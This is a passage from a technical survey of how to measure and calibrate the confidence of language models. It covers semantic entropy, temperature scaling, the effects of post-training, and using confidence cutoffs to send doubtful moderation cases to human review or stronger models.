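| Model | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
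| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The version of SelfCheckGPT shown here uses an entailment model to check whether the other samples support or contradict the main answer. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the length-adjusted score described earlier in this section (the geometric mean of the token probabilities). Perplexity needs only one answer, yet it ranked errors best for all four models.

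These results don't directly contradict those of Farquhar and colleagues, who compared semantic entropy with entropy over ten sampled answers rather than with the perplexity of a single answer. The questions also differed, and two of the eight question-answering datasets in *OpenHalDet* are multiple choice, where there is little variation in wording for the grouping to remove. Still, a developer who can read log-probabilities should test perplexity before resorting to repeated sampling.

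On school mathematics, semantic entropy performed close to chance for both Llama models, at 0.51 and 0.52, while SelfCheckGPT reached 0.81 and 0.77. This is probably because the models wrote out their reasoning. Two solutions can reach the same number by different steps, and an entailment check on the full text then puts them in different groups. Comparing only the final answers would avoid this.

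Li and colleagues also tested a substitute that needs less computation, a small classifier trained to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal state during a single answer. On question answering, the classifier matched or beat semantic entropy for all four models, with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.81. It requires access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed API can't use it.

### When the model repeats the same falsehood

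If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, all ten go in one group, so the semantic entropy is zero and agreement between samples is 100%. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not cover errors of this kind, such as misconceptions learned from the training data.

A model can often be wrong even when all its sampled answers to a question have the same meaning. Ma and colleagues found that about 44% of Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers were wrong on a set of short factual questions in Chinese, and about 25% on English trivia. For a larger model from Baidu, the figures were 23% and 14%. Semantic entropy can't rank these answers because it is zero for all of them.

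Their own method keeps the grouping but replaces the probabilities with logits. On the unanimous answers, it raised AUROC from 0.50 to between 0.59 and 0.67. The logits seem to contain some information that the softmax removes, but not enough to reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

Questions about popular misconceptions are a particularly hard test. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) sampled five answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a set of such questions. Average semantic entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, but semantic entropy distinguished the two with an AUROC of only 0.58.

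In long answers, a false claim can make the next one look more certain. Chakrabarti compared the first unsupported claim in a run with the unsupported claims that directly followed it. The later claims were nearly four times as common, and their semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower. A cutoff that catches the first false claim may therefore miss the ones that follow. The comparison covers only unsupported claims, so it doesn't show how well semantic entropy separates them from supported ones.

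The sampling temperature also affects the score. *HACK* (2025) measured semantic entropy on Mistral models and found more high-certainty hallucinations at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. A developer who lowers the temperature to make a product more consistent may also make its false answers look more reliable.

Refusals can also have low entropy. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained to decline unanswerable questions will output "I don't know" with as much certainty as it outputs a fact. This case is easier to handle because a program can usually recognise a refusal from its text.

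### Calibration at the level of meaning

Developers can also use the share of sampled answers in the largest group as a confidence score and check its calibration. A model is calibrated at the level of meaning if the most common answer is right 70% of the time on questions where this share is 70%.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured this in more than 650 experiments. They sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1 from models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or after writing out their reasoning. For the factual questions, another language model reduced each answer to a short standard form so that a program could group the answers.

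Nearly all models that had only been pre-trained were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Small models did as well as large ones. This is surprising because pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next token, not for the meaning of a whole answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the result with an argument about easy improvements. Suppose that when a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Moving a tenth of the total probability from that meaning to the others would reduce the average loss by

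0.6 × log(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023 nats per question.

The first term is negative because right answers become less probable, but the second is positive and larger in size. Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, so it should produce a correction like this if one is easy to learn.

They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated at the level of meaning exactly when no correction of this kind would reduce its loss. The rest of the explanation is less certain because it assumes that pre-training finds the corrections that are easy to learn, which they have only partly proved.

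A correction is easy only if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to give each answer. Otherwise it has no basis for making particular first tokens less probable. Such a prediction is plausible when the question is the capital of France, since the model only has to predict that it will name Paris, however it words the sentence, but it is much less plausible for a long calculation.

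Nakkiran and colleagues tested this condition by training small add-ons for five pre-trained models to predict each model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted well, the model tended to be well calibrated. Checking the add-on's predictions doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because the predictions are compared only with what the model goes on to write.

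Writing out the reasoning worsened calibration on mathematics, as the theory predicts, and made pre-trained models underconfident. On school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it. If 30 of 50 samples agree, the confidence is 0.60, even if answers with that much support are nearly always correct. In the pens example, the final token was overconfident instead, with a probability of 0.99 in every attempt.

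Most products use post-trained models, and post-training often made the models in these experiments overconfident. Good calibration in a pre-trained model is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot built from it is well calibrated. Sampling 50 answers to every question would also be too expensive for many products, and Nakkiran and colleagues present their work as mainly scientific.

### Fitting a temperature to meanings

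A developer can try to correct the shares by fitting a temperature. *Semantic Calibration of LLMs Through the Lens of Temperature Scaling*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, reported that a single fitted temperature can improve calibration at the level of meaning if the developer chooses a suitable loss function.

The later study by Lamb and colleagues gives detailed results for three post-trained models with seven or eight billion parameters. For each model and dataset, they fitted one temperature to the token probabilities, using about 60,000 labelled questions, then sampled ten new answers per test question at that temperature. They compared this with fixed temperatures of 1 and 0.5, which earlier studies of semantic entropy had used. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 7B, based on the share of answers in each group:

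| Dataset | Measure | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Fitted T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | Calibration error | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| TriviaQA | AUROC | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.853 |
| Natural Questions | Calibration error | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 |
| Natural Questions | AUROC | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.769 |
| SQuAD | Calibration error | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| SQuAD | AUROC | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.780 |

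The calibration error here is ECE computed with equal numbers of answers in each bin, and the AUROC is for semantic entropy. Compared with T = 0.5, fitting the temperature at least halved the calibration error on the first two datasets. On SQuAD, where the model was given a passage containing the answer, calibration was already good, and fitting made it slightly worse.

Error ranking improved on all three datasets. This was possible because the system draws new answers at the new temperature, which changes the groups, whereas rescaling a finished list of two-option scores could not improve the ranking. Questions on which all ten samples used to agree may now produce different amounts of disagreement, so a cutoff can separate them.

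Lamb and colleagues also tried more flexible corrections, including one that sets a separate temperature for each token. These generally did worse than a single temperature. Their explanation is that the flexible methods reduce the training loss by adjusting the probabilities of common filler words, which have little bearing on whether the answer is right.

In the table, Qwen's calibration error on Natural Questions falls from 0.487 at T = 1 to 0.319 at T = 0.5. This is puzzling because Qwen is already heavily overconfident at T = 1, and halving the temperature should normally make its samples agree even more. Lower temperatures can reduce agreement in unusual cases, as the earlier two-token example showed, but a difference this large makes the comparison with the fixed settings hard to interpret.

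The choice of which answer to release also matters. Earlier studies measured entropy over the sampled answers but graded a separate answer generated at a low temperature. Lamb and colleagues instead took the answer from the group with the highest confidence, which raised the AUROC on SQuAD at the fitted temperature from 0.707 to 0.780. Part of that gain may come from the grading, since they drew up to four answers from the group and counted the response as right if any of them matched the reference.

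## Experiments on temperature, accuracy and calibration

In tests by Lamb and colleagues, the same temperature affected both the answers and the confidence. Most researchers study these effects separately. Some vary the sampling temperature and mostly measure accuracy, while others fit a temperature that leaves the answers unchanged and check whether the confidence matches the accuracy.

### Does a lower sampling temperature make answers more accurate?

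Guides to using language models often recommend a low temperature for factual work. *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024) noted that such guides rarely cite evidence, and tested the advice on nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each model answered 100 multiple-choice questions, on subjects from law to medicine, ten times at each temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Average accuracy hardly changed across this range. Renze and Guven also tested GPT-3.5 at higher temperatures. Its text became incoherent, and its accuracy fell to zero at about 1.6.

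These flat averages are better evidence than the paper's significance tests. The tests treat the results at each temperature as if they came from different questions, although the questions were the same throughout. This makes a small effect hard to detect, and probably also explains why seven of the nine p-values were above 0.95, when about one in twenty would be expected by chance.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared newer models question by question, which is a more sensitive test. Its 1,094 questions cover facts on which sources disagree, such as the year Frederick Douglass was born, and a model gets full credit only if it gives every documented answer. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 changed the share of full-credit answers by at most 0.46 percentage points for four open models from the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6, GPT-OSS and Gemma 4 families, and none of the changes was statistically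 significant.

Other tests found larger effects in both directions. *ORThought* (2025), on turning logistics problems into mathematical models, got its best results at temperature 0 for most problem types. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports that two Gemma 4 models were insensitive to temperature and that a GPT-OSS model did better at higher temperatures when it reasoned for longer. It also reports one case in which a temperature of 1 lowered the score by 12 percentage points.

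Some of the large differences in accuracy between temperatures are probably noise. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) compared two temperatures for Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 4 Sonnet on twelve groups of tasks. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy differed by 27 points on one group and by 13.5 points in the opposite direction on another. Averaged over all twelve groups, each model's accuracy differed by less than 2 points.

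Small samples can also make temperature look important for reasoning models. In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, Salah and Muneer (2026) tested Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level problems, using two prompts for each. With reasoning on, the model got 42 of 78 answers right at temperature 0 and 43 at temperature 1. With reasoning off, it got 7 right at temperature 0 and 3 at temperature 1. Salah and Muneer conclude that the benefit of reasoning grows from 6-fold to 14-fold as the temperature rises, but nearly all of that growth comes from four fewer right answers without reasoning.

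### Fabrication and endless loops

Developers also lower the temperature in the hope that the model will invent less. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) reports the largest test of this, on 35 open models. Roig, who works for Kamiwaza AI, generated documents from a database, so the right answers were known. Some questions were about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer was a fabrication.

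Roig compared four temperatures in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature 0 was the most accurate setting in 60% of them and produced the least fabrication in 47%. Roig takes the 47% to mean that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models, but it doesn't support that conclusion. With four settings, temperature 0 would produce the least fabrication in about a quarter of cases if temperature made no difference, or somewhat more often because its repeated runs are nearly identical, which makes their average noisier.

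With 32,000 tokens of documents, a model's accuracy typically differed by about 2 points between its best and worst temperatures, while the best and worst models were 72 points apart. *Grounded Optimization* (2026) had GPT-4.1-nano rewrite personal documents and detected an average of 2.48 hallucinations at temperature 0 and 1.80 at temperature 1. The standard deviations were larger than the averages, so this doesn't show an effect of temperature either.

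Temperature had a much clearer effect on endless loops. With 128,000 tokens of documents, 14% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies ran to the length limit at temperature 0, compared with 2% at temperature 1. For GLM 4.7 with 200,000 tokens, the figures were 2.59% and 0.05%. Whisper's fallback and Google's advice for Gemini 3 also address looping.

### Repeatable answers can be wrong

An average can stay the same while the results on individual questions change completely. Here are two invented questions:

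| | Right at T = 1 | Right at T = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question A | 70% | 100% |
| Question B | 30% | 0% |
| **Average** | **50%** | **50%** |

At temperature 0, the model always gives its favourite answer, which is right on question A and wrong on question B.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically drew 1,500 answers to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. They found two patterns in four open models, and almost every question followed one of them. In the first, the model was always right at temperature 0 and became less reliable as the temperature rose. In the second, it was always wrong at 0, was sometimes right at higher temperatures, and then got worse again. For some questions in the second group, a very slight increase from 0 was enough to move the model away from the wrong answer.

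A model can therefore answer consistently and still be unreliable. A customer who asks question B a hundred times at temperature 0 gets the same wrong answer each time, and a test that checks only for consistent replies will not detect the error.

Variation becomes useful if software can recognise a right answer, for example by running tests on code. Five attempts at question B have an 83% chance of including a right answer at temperature 1 and no chance at temperature 0. Orly and colleagues found that the best single temperature depends on the number of attempts. It may also depend on training. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) found that the best temperature for combining many answers from Mistral 7B was lowest for the pre-trained model, higher after training to follow instructions, and highest after training on the task itself.

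Raising the temperature does not necessarily make disagreement between samples a better sign of errors. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) raised the sampling temperature in steps from 0.3 to 1.2. The samples generally disagreed more often, but the AUROC for detecting hallucinations did not consistently improve.

Temperature 0 does not guarantee repeatability. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of additions can matter. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that processes many users' requests together may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how busy it is. The effect on the logits is tiny, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one has the higher logit, and the model then continues from a different token.

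Roig ran Qwen3 235B at temperature 0 on two servers with the same type of hardware, and it fabricated answers to 24.0% of the trick questions on one and 21.6% on the other. DeepSeek V3.1 had a larger gap. Its rate was 6.35% on Nvidia hardware and 14.38% on AMD. Roig suspects that different versions of the software running the model caused this gap, since other models behaved similarly on both types of hardware. A developer who records only the model's name and the temperature may therefore be unable to reproduce a result.

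### Fitted temperatures in image classifiers

The evidence for fitted temperatures begins with Guo and colleagues, who tested them mainly on image classifiers and also on a few small text classifiers. These are some of their results:

| Task | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | ResNet-110 | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ImageNet photographs, 1,000 classes | ResNet-152 | 5.5% | 1.9% |
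| Newsgroup posts, 20 topics | Deep averaging network | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| Reuters news, 8 topics | Deep averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% |

The fitted temperature removed more than nine tenths of the calibration error in the first row and about half in the third. It did not improve the Reuters classifier, which was already well calibrated. Accuracy did not change in any case, because temperature scaling does not change which class has the highest probability.

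Guo and colleagues also tried vector scaling, which can adjust each class separately, and found that it learned nearly the same multiplier for every class. The networks were apparently overconfident in much the same way across classes, which may explain why a single temperature worked so well. They became overconfident late in training. On the small photographs, one network's error rate fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities on unseen images got worse, as measured by cross-entropy.

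Guo and colleagues found that larger networks tended to be worse calibrated, which suggested that calibration would get worse as models grew. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers and found that it had not. Some of the newest and most accurate models were among the best calibrated, including vision transformers, which use an architecture originally designed for language. These models were still better calibrated than older ones after a temperature had been fitted to each model.

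The amount of training data didn't explain the difference. With a temperature fitted in each case, one model had an ECE of 0.0185 whether it was pre-trained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the architecture matters more. Within most families, larger models were more accurate but still slightly worse calibrated on familiar images. So a developer cannot tell whether a model is overconfident from how new it is.

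### What post-training does to token probabilities

Post-training seems to affect the calibration of language models a great deal. Calibration plots in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 show that the pre-trained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and that the match was worse after post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues later found much the same when they measured confidence by the share of sampled answers with the same meaning.

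*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested open models on 22,267 questions at each stage of post-training and found that their token probabilities became sharper every time. Sharper probabilities are overconfident only if accuracy does not rise to match them, so studies that measure both are more informative.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained the same model, Qwen3-4B, in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to predict the tokens of good example answers. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to favour the better of two answers. For classification tasks, they took the confidence from the probability of the chosen label. For other tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The results are averages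 over seven benchmarks:

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly did best. The training data covered the same seven benchmarks, so the result shows what it can do on familiar tasks.

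The paper's abstract also claims that reinforcement learning and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", which the table only partly supports. Both methods improved ECE, and only DPO reduced AUROC. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, since a model that is nearly certain of everything looks better calibrated when it makes fewer mistakes. That explanation fits some of the benchmarks but not the trivia questions, where reinforcement learning reduced ECE from 0.255 to 0.191 while accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. Qwen3-4B had also been trained with reinforcement learning before the experiment, so the comparison can't show the effect of that earlier training.

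The released model's scores were mostly close to 0 or 1, which makes a cutoff hard to adjust. When Xie and colleagues used the scores to decide which trivia questions needed a document search, raising the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions searched only from 25% to 31%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

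A reasoning model's token probabilities can mean different things at different points in its reply. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason about mathematics. One copy imitated a larger model's correct solutions, and another received a reward for each correct final answer. A third wrote its own solutions and learned from the larger model's token probabilities for them, a method called on-policy distillation.

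Their confidence score is higher when the probabilities for the next token are more concentrated. They first measured it before the model had written anything, to see whether it predicted which problems the model would solve. They then sampled many complete solutions and compared a majority vote among all of them with a vote among the most confident 10%:

| Further training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
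| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitation | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

An AUROC of 0.320 is well below chance. Before it started reasoning, the reinforcement-learning model tended to be more confident about the problems it went on to get wrong. A system that passed its low-confidence problems to a stronger model would therefore have passed on the ones it was more likely to get right. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.680, the highest of the four, but a developer would need labelled problems to discover this.

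The same model's confidence after reasoning was the most useful. Choosing the solutions with the highest confidence improved its accuracy but lowered accuracy for the imitation and distillation models. Towards the end, the distillation model's confidence became higher for wrong solutions than for right ones.

More than half of the reinforcement-learning model's 5.4-point gain came from one contest, AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. All the problems were mathematical and all the copies came from one small model, so the pattern may differ for other subjects or models. The main experiments test only how well confidence ranks problems and solutions, although the paper's full title includes the word "calibration".

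### Stated confidence

If post-training distorts token probabilities, a model's stated confidence might be more accurate. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) reported that, for models trained with human feedback, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than token probabilities. This is useful to developers who can't get log-probabilities, but stated confidence may still be poorly calibrated even when it is better than token probabilities.

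Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling with Confidence*, asked two small models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10 along with each answer. Averaged over three sets of text questions, these ratings had an AUROC of 0.554 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.569 for Llama 3.2 3B, only slightly better than chance. The share of ten sampled answers that agreed performed much better, with AUROCs of 0.744 and 0.721. It was also better calibrated for both models, though it requires ten times as many answers.

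Yang and colleagues then trained both models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy rose for both. The ECE of their stated confidence fell from 0.337 to 0.300 for Qwen but rose from 0.276 to 0.380 for Llama. When the reward also depended on whether high confidence went with right answers, ECE fell to 0.107 for Qwen and 0.159 for Llama, and accuracy was about the same as before or slightly higher. Whether reinforcement learning makes a model overconfident therefore depends largely on what the developers reward.

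### Temperatures for each task or token

Post-training varies from model to model, so one temperature may not suit them all. Two methods from 2024 were designed to predict the right temperature. Thermometer trains a small extra network on several tasks. The network then predicts a temperature for a new task from the language model's internal features, so the developer needs no labelled answers for that task. Adaptive Temperature Scaling predicts a separate temperature for each token from the model's internal state.

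Thermometer addresses a real problem, because developers often lack labels, but the quality of the temperature it predicts depends on how similar the new task is to its training tasks. The case for per-token temperatures is weaker for calibrating whole answers, since a single temperature generally did better in tests by Lamb and colleagues.

The best temperature also depends on what it is meant to match. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) fitted a temperature for each combination of model and group of exam questions, to make the model's probabilities resemble the spread of people's answers. Larger models generally needed higher temperatures because they put nearly all their probability on one option. Raising the temperature is sensible when simulating a class of pupils, some of whom will choose wrong answers, but it would make the confidence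 too low for a model that is nearly always right.

### When the inputs change

A fitted temperature corrects a model's confidence for a particular set of questions. In the earlier two-option example, a temperature of 2.6 lowered the model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.70 to match its accuracy. If customers start asking harder questions and accuracy drops to 60%, the logits may stay the same. The system would then still report 0.70, but matching the new accuracy would take a temperature of 5.4.

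Guo and colleagues assumed that the labelled examples and the later ones came from the same source. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers on data from different sources. According to a summary by Minderer and colleagues, accuracy and calibration both got worse, and methods that improved calibration on familiar data did not always help on unfamiliar data. Minderer and colleagues saw the same decline when they blurred or otherwise damaged photographs, but it was slower for the newest models. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones on the damaged images but worse calibrated on familiar ones.

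For language models, Yang and colleagues measured the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions like those used in training and on two other collections, AGIEval and MMLU. These are the ECE figures:

| Training | Familiar questions | AGIEval | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.448 | 0.375 | 0.188 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.285 | 0.377 | 0.239 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 0.076 | 0.154 | 0.092 |
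| Supervised fine-tuning on measured accuracy | 0.098 | 0.105 | 0.098 |

The ECE of the model in the third row was twice as high on AGIEval as on familiar questions, though still much lower than the untrained model's. The model in the last row was fine-tuned on how often the original model got each question right in ten attempts. Its ECE hardly changed between collections, but its average accuracy was 53%, compared with 64.5% for the model in the third row.

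A model can become much less accurate when its input documents are longer. In Roig's tests, GLM 4.6 got 93% of answers right with 32,000 tokens of documents and 38% with 200,000. Roig didn't measure confidence, but if the model was calibrated on the shorter documents, its average confidence would have had to fall by about 56 percentage points on the longer ones to stay calibrated. A confidence cutoff set on short contracts therefore needs a new test before it is used on long ones.

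### What a benchmark's calibration error shows

Even a perfectly calibrated model rarely has a measured ECE of zero, because the share of right answers in each bin varies by chance, just as 20 tosses of a fair coin usually don't give exactly ten heads. The resulting gaps between accuracy and confidence don't cancel across bins, because ECE averages their sizes regardless of direction.

The effect is large when the bins are small. Yang and colleagues describe using 20 answers per bin. If a perfectly calibrated model had 65% confidence in every answer, its expected ECE would be about 0.08 with bins of that size and less than 0.01 with 2,000 answers per bin. The 0.076 in the table above may therefore be almost entirely noise, in which case calibration on AGIEval is comparatively worse than a doubling of ECE suggests. Minderer and colleagues also warn that estimates of ECE can be strongly biased,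 and checked their results with several versions of ECE and with the Brier score.

A model can also have a low ECE and be too inaccurate to be useful. Yang and colleagues tested an earlier training method, SaySelf, that rewards only calibration. It gave Llama 3.2 3B the lowest average ECE of the methods they tried, 0.081, but accuracy fell from 44% to 23%. Yang and colleagues warn that a model trained this way can become "calibrated but wrong" by learning to give wrong answers and report low confidence in them.

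Benchmark results are most useful for choosing what to test. They show, for example, that a developer using a reasoning model should try measuring confidence both before and after the reasoning, and that a few labelled examples may be enough to reveal a reversed score. They don't give the error rate at a score of 0.90 in a particular product, because each product has its own prompts, documents, software and customers. To estimate that rate, the developer has to label a sample of the product's own answers, as in the earlier check on Microsoft's confidence scores.

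## Experiments on withholding and escalating low-confidence answers

A labelled sample can also show whether withholding the least confident answers removes mistakes, which calibration error alone doesn't show. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested both calibration and withholding on content moderation, where a system can send doubtful items to human reviewers.

### Moderating 1,400 items

Hu took 198 to 200 items from each of seven publicly available safety benchmarks, about half harmful and half benign. The items included prompts, dialogues, statements about social groups, and descriptions of moral and immoral acts. Six open general-purpose models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, answered A to flag an item or B not to. Hu computed a confidence score from the probabilities of the two letters, rescaled to sum to 1, and also asked each model to state its confidence from 1 to 10.

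All six models were overconfident. Hu fitted a temperature for each model on half of the items, measured ECE on the other half, and repeated this with 20 random splits. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo 2 7B to 9.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, and they cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Rescaling changed none of the models' decisions and, because there were only two options, it also left the order of the cases by confidence unchanged.

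To simulate human review, Hu removed each model's least confident half and measured the error rate on the rest:

| Model | ECE, token probabilities | ECE after fitting T | ECE, stated confidence | Error rate, no review | Error rate, half reviewed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.126 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 0.136 | 0.044 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.168 | 0.037 | 0.105 | 0.173 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.195 | 0.051 | 0.086 | 0.205 | 0.084 |
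| Mistral 7B | 0.197 | 0.035 | 0.166 | 0.255 | 0.120 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.127 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.322 | 0.247 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.368 | 0.118 | 0.189 | 0.464 | 0.332 |

Hu left Qwen2.5 32B out of the ranking because it ran at mixed numerical precision. Of the other five models, OLMo had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), yet about a quarter of its most confident answers were wrong. Reviewing the least confident half of Gemma's answers would catch 76% of its mistakes. The same review would catch 62% of OLMo's mistakes, not far above the 50% expected from reviewing a random half.

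OLMo's low ECE means only that its confidence was roughly right on average. It got 68% of the items right, and an ECE of 0.127 implies that its confidence averaged no higher than about 80%. A model can have a low ECE while giving its right and wrong answers similar scores, like the flat model in the first section. OLMo's ECE was also much lower on benign items (0.063) than on harmful ones (0.310), more than half of which it failed to flag.

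Llama made the opposite mistake and flagged 85% of the benign items, so it was right on only 15% of them. Its ECE stayed at 0.118 even after fitting a temperature, probably because a temperature can't lower two-option confidence below 0.50.

The choice of model affected the error rate more than review did. With half of its decisions reviewed, OLMo still had a higher error rate on the unreviewed half than Gemma had with no review.

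### Why the better-calibrated score ranked errors worse

For all six models, stated confidence had a lower ECE than the unadjusted token probabilities but was worse at ranking errors. Gemma's area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, was 0.082 with token probabilities and 0.097 with stated confidence.

The likely reason is that a scale from 1 to 10 is coarse. Suppose a model gives one answer a token probability of 0.9999 and another 0.99. Both are far too high for a model that is often wrong, but the difference between them may still be informative. At a temperature of 6, the probabilities become 0.82 and 0.68. If the model instead rates both answers 8 out of 10, the ratings are closer to its real accuracy, but a cutoff can't separate the two answers.

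For most models, agreement between five sampled answers was even worse at ranking errors. Five answers to a two-option question can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so there are only three possible scores.

After Hu fitted a temperature, token probabilities were also better calibrated than stated confidence for every model except OLMo. A developer with both token probabilities and labelled cases therefore has little reason to prefer stated confidence in a task like this. Developers using GPT-5.4 mini, which Hu also tested, don't have this choice because its API doesn't provide token probabilities.

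### What balanced two-option items leave out

Half of Hu's items are harmful, and the results would be very different on a platform where harmful posts are rare. On the balanced items, 77% of Gemma's flags are right. If only 2% of posts were harmful and Gemma's false-positive and false-negative rates stayed the same, about 6% of its flags would be right. A temperature fitted to the balanced items would leave the confidence of those flags far too high. Gemma would be wrong on 27% of posts and OLMo on 11%, which would change the order of the models, but a program that never flagged anything would be wrong on only 2%.

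The order of the options also matters. On descriptions of moral and immoral acts, OLMo missed 80% of the immoral ones when (A) meant "flag". When Hu swapped the letters, OLMo missed only 2% but flagged 73% of the moral ones. Hu used only one order when measuring calibration and review, so some of the measured confidence may have come from a bias toward one letter.

The models are small, and a one-letter verdict avoids the problems of wording, length and reasoning that affect longer answers. Hu's figures also include no assumptions about the reviewers, who might make mistakes on the hardest cases.

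### Learning when to escalate

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) combined several signals into one score for moderation. The models could answer yes, no, "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". A regression trained on labelled cases then used the token probabilities, the stated confidence and any "inconclusive" answer to predict whether the model's decision was right. The system sent a case to a person if the predicted chance of a right decision was below a single cutoff.

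For GPT-4o mini on a set of 900 text decisions, the reported F1 scores imply these counts:

| Method | Sent to review | Mistakes caught | Mistakes missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust every decision | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Best single score | 331 | 117 | 33 |
| Learned score | 148 | 105 | 45 |

The learned score caught nearly as many mistakes with less than half the reviews. Bachar and colleagues report that it cut costs from $132 to $38, but their formula counts the benefit of each caught mistake twice, because it leaves out the mistake's cost and then also subtracts it.

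The results change when each cost is counted only once. In the paper, a review costs about 0.64 times as much as a missed mistake. If a missed mistake costs 1, the total cost is 150 for trusting every decision, 140 for using the learned score and 245 for using the best single score. The learned score is still far better than the best single score, but only slightly better than having no reviewers. At that price, a review is worthwhile only when the model has at least a 64% chance of being wrong.

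For GPT-4o, the learned score cut the number of reviews from 275 to 151, but AUROC rose only from 0.905 to 0.906, so most of the reduction probably came from a better-placed cutoff rather than better ranking. A developer could also try improving the cutoff with a single score.

On 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, the learned score raised AUROC from 0.84 to 0.89 for GPT-4o mini but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each test set contained only 45 mistakes, so some of these differences may be noise.

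The learned score needed about 3,500 labelled training cases for the text dataset, whereas a few hundred may be enough to set one cutoff. But the "inconclusive" answers indicate what to do next. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and using cases with unclear definitions to improve the moderation policy.

### Cascades and the length of the answer

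In a cascade, a cheap model answers every question, and a program compares the model's confidence in each answer with a cutoff. If the confidence is high enough, the user gets that answer. Otherwise, the program defers the question to a more expensive model. If the models cost 1 and 10 units per question and the program defers 20% of questions, the average cost is 3 units per question.

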